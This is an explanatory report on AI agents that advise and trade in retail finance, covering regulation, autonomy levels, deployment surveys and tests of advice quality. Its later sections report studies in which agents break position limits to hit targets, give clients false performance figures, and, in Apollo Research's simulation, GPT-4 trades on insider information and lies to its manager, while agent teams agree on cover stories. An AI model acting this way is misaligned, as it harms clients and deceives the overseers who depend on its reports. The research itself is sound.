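# Safeguards for autonomous AI in financial advice and wealth management

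## What changes when software both advises and acts?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a brokerage account, that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Agents can now compare investments for individual customers, recommend one, place the order and move the money. Under financial law, a firm's duties differ depending on whether it recommends an investment, only buys it on request, or chooses and buys without asking. An agent that does all of this in one conversation spans several categories that lawmakers drew up for human advisers and brokers.

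### Guidance, advice, dealing and management

Suppose a 58-year-old saver has £200,000 in a bank account and hopes to stop work in her mid-sixties. She can get help with the money in four ways, which differ in who makes the decision.

Guidance is general information. A bank or a public helpline can explain how a pension works or why shares carry more risk than cash, but it doesn't recommend what a person should do. This kind of help is growing in the UK. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports that new rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, let high-street banks offer free guidance on pensions and investments from April 2026.

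Regulated advice is a personal recommendation about a financial product. For example, an adviser might ask a saver about her income, debts and plans, then recommend that she put £120,000 into a particular fund. In most countries, only an authorised firm may give this advice. The saver still decides whether to follow it.

In execution-only dealing, the client picks the fund and a broker carries out the order without judging whether the fund suits her. If it halves in value, she bears the loss. Discretionary management is at the other extreme. She signs an agreement that sets out her aims and limits, and the manager then buys and sells without asking her before each trade.

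Suitability is the requirement that advice fit the client's aims, finances, knowledge and ability to bear loss. It covers a discretionary manager's trades as well as an adviser's recommendations, but not an execution-only order. A fund of small-company shares might suit the saver if she has a good pension elsewhere, but be quite unsuitable if the £200,000 is all she has.

Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. In the United States, investment advisers owe it under federal law. An adviser who steers a client towards a fund because it pays him a commission, and hides the commission from her, breaches the duty even if the fund suits her.

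All of these rules work best when someone can identify when the recommendation and the decision were made, which can be hard with an AI agent. The saver might ask what a bond fund is, then whether she should own one, then tell the agent to sort it out. In ten minutes, she has gone from guidance through advice to something very like discretionary management.

### From the robo-adviser to the agent

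Robo-advisers have managed money for ordinary clients since the early 2010s, and they trade without asking first. A typical one turns the client's answers to a questionnaire into a risk score and uses the score to choose one of a few ready-made portfolios. It then rebalances from time to time, selling some of what has risen and buying what has fallen to restore the original proportions. Every step follows fixed rules, so both the firm and an auditor can work out in advance which portfolio any set of answers leads to.

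An assistant that recommends, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, writes a new answer to whatever the client types. It can take into account her bank statements or her worries about a divorce, and it is not limited to a short list of permitted outputs. This makes it far more flexible than a questionnaire, but also harder to check, because a model can give different answers to similar questions. The assistant only produces text, though, so a bad recommendation does no damage until a person acts on it.

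An agent that executes trades combines the assistant's open-ended judgement with the robo-adviser's power to act. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, attributes the change to the model's connection to "tools, workflows and permissions". Through that connection, an agent that misreads a client's wishes can sell her investments without a person reviewing the decision. Mills also warns that companies use "agentic" loosely, sometimes for old rule-based workflows with little autonomy, so a client can't rely on the label to know which kind of system she is using.

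### Five roles for the human

How much the client delegates can vary a great deal even within one product. Mills describes the range as an autonomy spectrum, a scale taken from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It has five steps, each named after what is left for the human to do. (The name "consultant" is easy to misread. It is the human whom the AI consults.)

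| Human's role | Division of work | Example in Mills | The saver with £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps on demand | Summarises product terms | Asks what a fund's charges mean |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act together | Compares savings products, with the user refining the search | Narrows a list of savings accounts with the AI |
| Consultant | AI leads, human gives guidance | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | Receives a plan to invest £80,000 and states how much risk she accepts |
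| Approver | AI acts, human signs off key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | Checks a transfer that the AI has prepared and authorises it before any money moves |
| Observer | AI executes, human monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review | Sets limits once, then reads a log of trades |

The difficulties differ from step to step. The operator's main worry is accuracy. If the AI misstates a fund's charge, the saver can look up the figure, and her money has not moved.

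As a collaborator and then a consultant, she risks relying too much on the AI. Its suggestions start to carry the influence of advice, and Mills expects that people won't challenge them enough. This seems right, because someone who has accepted twenty sensible suggestions will probably check the next one less carefully. When she becomes an approver, the AI does the preparation, and her protection depends increasingly on how well she or the firm set the permissions beforehand.

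The observer faces different problems, which Mills groups as consent, accountability, auditability and redress (the client's means of having a loss put right). Suppose that in March the saver tells an agent to keep her money "reasonably safe", and in October it sells a bond fund at a loss. It isn't clear whether she consented to that sale, whether the decision belonged to her, to the brokerage or to the company that built the agent, or whether anyone could reconstruct the reasons for it from the log. The earlier problems also remain, because an observer's agent can still get a charge wrong, and she has fewer chances to notice.

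Legally, the observer is in a similar position to a discretionary manager's client, with one large difference. The manager is an authorised firm that must meet the suitability standard, whereas the observer may be using a general-purpose assistant, a product such as ChatGPT that its maker has not built or had authorised specifically for financial advice. Such assistants currently fall outside the regulatory perimeter, which covers activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation, according to the notes to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. A tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it.

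Mills does not predict that everything will drift towards the observer's end, and expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

### How far deployment has gone

Regulated firms have adopted agents quickly but given them little freedom. The best evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers responded to the survey, and that 105 of them completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

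Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of the firms, executed actions within predefined rules at 46%, and had conditional autonomy, where a human must approve certain actions, at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with limited real-time human involvement. The categories overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100%.

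The 46% figure could easily mislead, because the most common agents were for coding and office productivity, not for executing clients' trades. Even counting plans for the next twelve months, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments. Consumer uses have started more slowly than the FCA had expected. In December 2025 its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, forecast that early consumer-facing applications would arrive "in earnest" early in 2026, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

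These findings are self-reported and come from only about a hundred respondents, but they fit what is known of the largest institutions. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

Industry surveys give much higher figures for autonomy than the regulators' 2%. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes computer security, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those had given them "some level of autonomy", according to Cybersecurity Dive's summary. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all firms have agents with some autonomy.

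Most of that gap probably comes from differing definitions. An agent that answers a routine customer query unaided has some autonomy, and customer service was among the main uses in the Alliance's survey. If the UK regulators had counted as loosely, their figure would have been at least the 46% of firms with rule-bound execution, which is not far from 58%. The samples also differ, since the Alliance surveyed 340 IT and security professionals around the world. The sponsor had an interest in the subject, as the research was commissioned by Anjuna, a company that works on software for governing autonomous systems, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?* reports from the same survey that 85% of respondents believe agents will initiate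 and execute payments for consumers. That figure reflects expectations for the industry and does not show how many of the respondents' own firms plan to allow such payments.

All these numbers have a bigger gap, because they cover only the agents that firms deploy and not the ones that customers bring with them. In the United States, the retail brokerages Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents, which execute trading strategies using criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets a customer's agent spend on a credit card. Private investors can therefore already give an agent a power that the big trading houses withhold from theirs. Mills, who cites both brokerages, expects more people to build such personal agents. He also expects Google, Apple and Amazon to offer more research, comparison, planning and certain payments through their consumer platforms, but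 considers it uncertain whether people will regularly delegate major financial decisions.

### The case for letting agents act

The argument in favour starts from the fact that the present system serves most people badly. Only 9% of UK consumers take traditional financial advice, a shortfall the industry calls the advice gap. About £300bn sits in low-interest accounts. Mills cites FCA survey figures showing that 61% of adults with at least £10,000 they could invest hold three-quarters or more of it in cash. Some of them are right to do so because they will need the money soon, but it seems unlikely that most are.

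Better information alone may not help much, because many people who know about a better account never open it. If the saver's £200,000 earns 1% when she could easily get 4%, her inertia costs her £6,000 a year. An assistant can remind her every year without anything changing, but an agent with permission to move the money would fix the problem. Mills considers the most powerful benefit to be good outcomes that do not depend on customers being financially capable or paying constant attention. People whom human advisers seldom reach stand to gain the most.

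Some people want AI that manages their money, but how many depends heavily on the question. For the Mills Review, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026. It found that 36% would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% would use AI that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% would use AI that acts autonomously on goals set in advance. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* estimates the last group at around 11 million adults. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey that asked 2,000 UK consumers about specific tasks. It found that 41% would let an assistant cancel unused subscriptions without asking each time, but only 17% would let AI move their savings for a better rate and 10%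 would let it buy and sell investments. The 10% figure is more relevant to an agent that would run the saver's portfolio.

Mills also reports that around 26% of people trust general-purpose assistants for financial advice. The survey behind this figure, Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, asked the slightly weaker question of whether such tools provide reliable financial "information or advice". Nearly all of the 26% who agreed chose "somewhat reliable", and just 1% of the whole sample chose "completely reliable".

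People currently use AI more cautiously than either number suggests. Only 16% of those who manage any personal finances use AI to do so, and just 14% of these users give it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. Among people who used AI to help choose a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, compared its answer with other sources before acting. This checking is a safeguard that customers give up when they let an agent act without asking them.

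The people most willing to give AI control of their finances tend to be less sceptical of it. In the Yonder/FCA survey, 51% of regular AI users who trust AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them would be likely to use an autonomous financial agent, compared with 21% of the sceptical group. More of the trusting group also thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong (39% against 18%). No formal route to redress exists for someone who takes investment advice from a general-purpose assistant, but only 40% of all respondents knew this. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% believed they had at least one protection that they do not have.

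## How sound is the financial advice AI systems give today?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people's trust in general-purpose assistants is reasonable for some money questions but badly misplaced for others. Current models explain the general principles of investing correctly, and most of their advice on saving is sensible. They are much weaker on the details of tax and financial products, and at tailoring recommendations to an individual.

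### Exams, simulations and consumer tests

AI models do very well on professional exams. According to New York University's Stern School of Business, advanced models can now score well above the pass mark on the CFA Level III exam, the last of three for a leading qualification in investment management. They can do this without internet access, which they could not 18 months earlier. Most models did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions, but their essay marks varied widely. A pass shows that a model understands portfolios and risk, but not that it knows this year's British pension rules or will think to ask a client about her debts.

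The most thorough academic test of everyday advice is *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances in their own words and request advice on spending and investing, which GPT-5.2 then provided. They simulated people who followed its advice every year from age 22 to 89, through pay rises, job losses and market swings, and compared the results with respondents' actual behaviour and with the optimal plan under economic theory.

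The advice would move most people in the right direction. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while many real respondents of every age had very little. Nearly all the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion they held in shares fell after about age 45. GPT-5.2's mistakes were subtler. It told people who lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to get by, told retired people to spend too little, and let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

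AI systems do less well on tests that use ordinary British consumers' questions. The consumer organisation Which? published one such test in November 2025 and a second in 2026. Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advisers, released a larger one, *Artificial Authority*, in September 2026.

| Test | Tools | Questions | Marking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, 2025 | Six, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI | 40 on money, law, health and consumer rights | Which? experts, out of 100 | Overall scores from 55% to 71% |
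| Which?, 2026 | Free versions of five | 15 on money | Which? experts, out of 100 | Accuracy from 58% to 67% |
| Saturn, 2026 | 18 models, free and paid | 121 on UK personal finance, each asked five times | Saturn's own team, pass or fail | 57% of answers failed |

Saturn's result looks far worse, but stricter marking probably explains much of the difference. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* reports that Saturn failed any answer that contained a factual error, missed a key point or left out an important warning. Which? gave partial credit, so an answer with four good points and one missing warning could score about 80% there but fail with Saturn. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose assistants are not good enough. Its 57% is best read as the share of answers that a careful adviser would want to correct, not the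 share that would cost someone money.

The two Which? tests can't show whether the tools improved, because they used different questions. Perplexity came top in the first and joint bottom in the second. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI reported getting different answers when it ran the questions with ChatGPT's search tool on. Josh Wilson, who ran the 2026 test, reasonably replied in Rowe's podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* that many people could still be harmed if even one user in twenty receives answers this bad.

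### Wrong facts about tax and products

Many of the costliest mistakes were simple factual errors. In Saturn's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule, which could have left a saver with a £17,500 tax charge. Claude also invented a rule that let graduates stop repaying student loans if they moved abroad. In the 2026 Which? test, ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, while Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

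Part of the problem is that financial information goes out of date. The best savings rate can change within a fortnight, and Wilson thinks the tools have trouble telling a current web page from an old one. They also tend to answer as if the user were American. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers check the past 60 to 180 days of medical history, whereas UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. Wilson got much better answers when he said where he was.

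Newer models generally did better than older ones in Saturn's test but still failed often, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of the time, and the average failure rate on harder questions was 88%. Developers have since released stronger models, so today's best model would probably fail less often, but people who use free versions may not benefit for some time.

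### Missing facts about the client

Even a model that gets all the rules right can give bad advice if it has little information about the client, and people don't provide much. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, people described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

Models can make up for missing information by asking for it. When Which? asked how large a mortgage it could get, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both the salary and the deposit, but Gemini and AI Overviews initially asked only for the salary. Saturn found a more dangerous gap in debt advice, where some models recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first. This is good advice for a person with two credit cards, but someone who is also behind on rent or council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs by following it.

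Giving models more information about a client helps less than one might expect, because they tend to rely heavily on one part of it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models detailed profiles of 1,000 invented clients and asked for portfolios built from 20 products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict each recommendation from the client's details. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Income hardly mattered. The full GPT-5.4 used a wider range of facts than GPT-4o, so this fault has shrunk. Web search helped unevenly, and it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

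Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found them generally capable of suitable advice. The two findings are compatible, because a portfolio can look reasonable while taking no account of the client's income. If the 58-year-old saver with £200,000 says she is comfortable with risk, a portfolio of 80% shares might look like a good match, but it could be disastrous if she has no pension and must start spending the money at 65.

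### Agreement with the client

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It matters in finance because clients often arrive with a mistaken belief or a bad plan. In its 2025 test, Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although a person can put at most £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to exceed the limit. The models may have lacked the correct figure, but it seems at least as likely that they didn't check the one in the question.

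A model may also raise the right concern and then drop it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. The model objects, but when the user replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding a good rate, it praises his research and suggests lenders. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

The best measurement of whether AI systems give way to users is fairly reassuring. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested AI agents that look up financial evidence in documents, and found that performance fell only slightly or modestly when users disputed correct answers. Those tasks had a reference answer that the agent could find. I expect models to give way more easily on matters of judgement, such as whether to borrow for a speculative investment. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 pushed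 most people towards better habits rather than simply endorsing the ones they had.

### Inherited investor biases

Models could easily pick up the biases of investors and advisers, because they learn from text those people wrote. But favoring fashionable investments doesn't seem to be a serious problem in newer models. GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds, and cryptocurrencies appeared in only 1.9% of its answers.

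GPT-5.2 gave men and women different investment advice. Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex and added a label such as "I am a man". GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks when the label was male, in otherwise identical prompts. This effect explained about a third of the gap between men and women in the recommended share of diversified stocks, and differences in what they wrote explained the rest. Simulated people who followed advice based on men's prompts had about 5% more wealth at age 60 than those who followed advice based on women's prompts. Adding labels for race made essentially no difference to the advice.

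### Different advice for the same person

Current models give much the same recommendation when asked exactly the same question twice. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the profiles of real US households. When they repeated a prompt, the recommended share of stocks moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average.

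People are less consistent. A US survey asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models the profiles of 800 of these households, once with each answer, and changed nothing else. Where the answers differed, the recommended stock share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. For the saver with £200,000, that would mean moving £48,000 to £70,000 into or out of shares because of an answer she might change on another day.

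Advice should change when a person's attitude really changes, and the 2008 financial crisis may have changed attitudes between the two surveys. But the models reacted about as strongly to a second set of answers, which people gave only six months apart with no crisis in between.

To estimate how far advice should move, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula from psychological testing that treats each answer as part true attitude and part noise. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and income predicted 0.21 of the variation in answers. Once those facts are taken into account, a new answer deserves a weight of (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If people like the saver typically choose level 2 and she chooses level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.3. Discounting her answer this way would make the swings in advice 2.4 to 3.3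 times smaller. The calculation assumes that a model's advice, when a note describes the answer as very reliable, reflects how the model would adjust a portfolio to a person's true attitude.

Warning the models that the client's answer was noisy also raised the recommended stock share for people unwilling to take any risk from 4% to 22%, which comes close to overruling them. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected a mistaken answer, and the models still responded when the client confirmed that her attitude had changed. Real clients may be less clear than the scripted one.

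### Errors that no single answer reveals

Some bad advice looks fine no matter how carefully one reads it. Suppose two assistants each recommend a fund to someone investing £10,000 for 30 years. Both funds hold the same shares and grow by 6% a year before fees, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1%.

After fees, the cheaper fund grows by 5.8% a year and turns £10,000 into about £54,300, while the more expensive one grows by 5% and reaches about £43,200. The gap of roughly £11,100 is more than the client originally invested, but it is only about £80 after the first year. An expert who saw only the recommendation for the more expensive fund might well approve it, since the fund is real, diversified and suitable for a long investment. She would notice the problem only if she compared the fee with those of similar funds, or looked at which funds the assistant recommends across hundreds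 of clients.

Too much caution is equally hard to see. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models studied recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, but with little reduction in long-term volatility. An investor could miss out on up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested. This is consistent with the more favourable findings on GPT-5.2, because advice can be less cautious than most people's own choices and still more cautious than a professional's.

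### How human advisers compare

Human advisers have many faults too. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) describes human advice as "costly, biased, and skewed toward the wealthy". Choukhmane and colleagues review evidence of low-quality advice, conflicts of interest, misconduct and differences in how advisers treat men and women.

Human advisers' recommendations also depend partly on who the advisers are. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professional and lay advisers how much various fictional investors should put into risky assets in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* Both groups responded to the investors' circumstances broadly as theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice. The professionals' own income and dislike of risk affected their recommendations more than the lay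 advisers' did. A client whose adviser dislikes risk may therefore end up with a more cautious portfolio.

AI systems can put too much weight on a client's stated risk tolerance, while human advisers may tailor their advice too little. Bakshi and colleagues cite a later study by Rumpf's group, which found an AI model about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers were. They also cite work that found human advisers often give similar portfolios to quite different clients.

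AI already looks competitive with human advisers at choosing portfolios once fees are counted. The King's study found that fees erased much of the human advisers' advantage. There is less reason to think that general-purpose assistants match a competent adviser on tax, pensions and debt. Which? had experts mark the assistants' answers but didn't test the experts themselves, so its scores don't show how the two compare. Still, inventing a savings account, as an assistant did, would get a human adviser into serious trouble.

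AI can also be more persuasive than human advisers, which increases the potential harm if a firm pays for its recommendations. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points, significantly more than human advisers with an incentive to promote it did.

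### Is flawed advice better than none?

Few people take traditional financial advice, so most people who consult an AI system are not giving up a good adviser. One could argue that developers should release AI advice without further safeguards, because even a flawed version is better than what people have now.

Many people would probably benefit from financial advice even if it is imperfect. Someone with no savings and no plan is likely to gain from advice to build an emergency fund, and someone who has kept long-term savings in a current account for years is likely to gain from moving some into a diversified fund. It doesn't matter very much if the model recommends holding 50% in stocks when the ideal share is 60%.

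The argument fails for people who would have been better off doing nothing. The saver who faces a £17,500 tax charge after following a chatbot's advice would have kept the money if she had left her pension alone. It also fails for people who would otherwise have found help elsewhere, such as from a government website or a debt charity that would tell a tenant to pay the rent first. The worst advice may well go to people with little money, who are more likely to use the free models that fail more often. Some errors are also hard to undo, unlike a slightly overcautious savings plan.

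There is very little evidence on how AI financial advice has affected real clients. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The figure relies on people's own accounts of why they lost money, and it doesn't show whether the advice did more harm than good because it leaves out people who gained. Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell says some advisers have heard from clients who received odd suggestions from AI and want to know whether acting on them did any damage, 金融界 reports. The large gains in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues come from simulated people who follow every recommendation for almost seventy years. The closest evidence from real investors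 concerns robo-advisers. These can improve financial decisions, according to Choukhmane and colleagues' review, but they follow fixed rules.

AI advice without safeguards should be compared with the same advice plus safeguards, so even if it were better than no advice on average, that would not justify leaving them out. Some safeguards take little effort. For example, a clarifying question about risk takes the client a few seconds and could keep her from moving a third of her savings because of a mistaken answer. The case for release without safeguards is even weaker for an agent that acts on its own recommendations, because the client may not see a mistake until the money has moved.

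## What goes wrong when an agent can act?

An agent that controls an account can lose money by making mistakes, by breaking rules to reach a target, or by acting on false or hostile material that someone has planted. Researchers have produced all three failures in experiments, mostly in simulated markets. Failure rates differ widely between models and also depend on the wording of the agent's instructions.

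### Honest mistakes and poor discipline

One of the fullest records of agents losing real money comes from DX Research Group, a company that runs platforms for AI traders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with the cryptocurrency ether. For 21 days in February and March 2026, an agent in each account traded 12 memecoins, joke cryptocurrencies with no business behind them. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and only 16% of accounts made a profit.

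The agents were only partly to blame for this, because each trade cost 2.3% in fees. An account that traded its whole balance every time would lose half of it after 30 trades even if prices never moved. The agents made about 85 transactions each, though many were probably for part of the balance. Still, a sensible trader would have traded much less with fees that high. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so either the larger accounts did much better than the median or a few accounts made large gains.

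The company's second platform gives more evidence of the agents' own errors. From June to August 2026, users' agents traded derivatives there at live prices, mostly with pretend money. In one week in August, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of retail accounts on the same exchange. These unflattering results are more credible because Barton and colleagues work for the company that built both platforms.

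Many of the losses came from poor discipline. The typical agent borrowed money to take positions five times the size of its stake. It kept to this ratio even though the wildest markets were almost six times as volatile as the calmest. When losses use up a trader's stake, the exchange closes the position by force. These forced closures ended only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. The agents were also bad at keeping gains. About 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point in their first day, and half of those still closed at a loss.

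Telling the agents to be careful didn't help. Some versions of the instructions required an agent to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents that did this calculation took positions just as large as those that didn't, and had forced closures more often.

Other failures were more mundane. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy instructions that had been deleted, and was still citing them three weeks later. Over one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic orders meant to limit losses. Either fault could harm the saver with £200,000. For example, she might tell her agent to stop buying shares and find a month later that it was still buying them.

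Agents have done better with ordinary shares, but not because they trade them well. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. No agent showed a statistically significant alpha, which is return beyond what its exposure to the market explains. In 2022, when share prices fell, all six models lost less than a fund that tracks the main US index, but only because they held fewer shares, and a client could easily mistake the smaller losses for trading skill.

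Options are harder to trade because their value depends on the price of another asset and can change quickly. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents typically lost money in every kind of task. The largest fall in their portfolios' value from a peak roughly tripled in tests that hid their current holdings from them, so a broken data feed could make an agent much riskier.

A stronger model may not solve these problems. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, but the models differed in consistency. When the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, while two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. In the advice tests, by contrast, repeating a question barely changed the recommended share of stocks. The changed choices did not measurably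 worsen results in the replay, but they would make it hard for a client to predict what an agent will do with her money.

Agents also have trouble staying within limits on total spending. *EAIR* (2026) put teams of agents in charge of compensating customers. An agent could approve a payment of up to $20 by itself, and the team could spend up to $40 a quarter. The teams overspent in 48 of 60 runs, in 47 of those through payments that were each within an agent's authority. The agents had access to the $40 limit but didn't reliably apply it to the next payment.

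### Breaking a limit to reach a target

Some losses fall between honest mistakes and misconduct, because the agent breaks a rule it appears to understand. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in five simulated jobs: managing a portfolio, quoting market prices, advising and lending, setting wages, and running an online platform. The agents acted through software tools, so the researchers could check the agents' actions as well as their writing.

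They measured harm as the share of completed actions that broke a rule on limits, honesty, discrimination or privacy. Cases in which an agent did nothing were excluded, so a model couldn't score well simply by refusing to work. The share ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest share, at 10.7%.

Position limits cap how much of a portfolio can go into one investment. All the models obeyed the limit when a user openly asked them to break it, but several broke it when they had only a return target and no request to break it.

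| Model | User asks for a breach | Return target only | After the target rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 2% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 31% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 94% | 100% |

The last column comes from a longer test of 30 rounds. All eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten rounds. Ling and colleagues then raised the target beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the breach rate averaged 87.5% over the next ten. Agents whose target stayed the same never broke the limit, so the higher target must have caused the breaches.

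Impossible targets are a harsh test, but real firms set them, and an agent can always report that it can't reach one. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 looked almost perfect in the single-decision test, so a firm that ran only that test would have had no warning. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The models also gave clients false figures. In one kind of case, a client mentions a competitor's higher return, and the agent can either claim a matching return or give its own product's true record. Though no one asked them to lie, the models falsified information in 31% to 71% of such actions. GLM-5, the safest model overall, did so in 62%.

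### The 2023 insider-trading simulation

Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4, under pressure, traded illegally in a simulation and then lied about it. Apollo, which studies deception by AI systems, presented the work to leaders from government, civil society and AI companies.

*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a demonstration in which GPT-4 played "Alpha", an investment system at a struggling fictional firm. Alpha received a message about a secret merger, with a warning that management would not want it to trade on the news. It first judged the trade too risky, but made it after more messages about the danger to the firm. It then told its manager that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and lied when she asked directly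 about the tip.

*GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-4 made the illegal trade in about 75% of 300 runs. It hid the tip from its manager after about 78% of those trades. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger, it said no about 88% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that GPT-4 did all three in about half of all runs.

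GPT-4 traded illegally much less often when it was under less pressure. When the researchers removed an email about the firm's poor performance, the rate of illegal trades fell to 10%, and with no pressure at all it fell to zero. Instructions discouraging illegal trades reduced the rate to about 8%, but GPT-4 hid the tip after about 95% of the illegal trades it still made.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the experimenters gave GPT-4 both its role and its goal, so the test can't show that the model formed an intention to deceive by itself. This is a fair point about intent, but it matters less to a client. Firms also give their agents roles and goals, and an illegal trade in her account harms her just as much wherever the motive came from.

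Splitting the work between agents may make misconduct more likely. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with seven older models that anyone can download. A single agent traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Teams in which one agent gathered information, another planned and a third decided did so in 68.2% of runs, and some teams agreed on a cover story. Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, reduced the teams' rate to 37%.

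### Newer models under pressure

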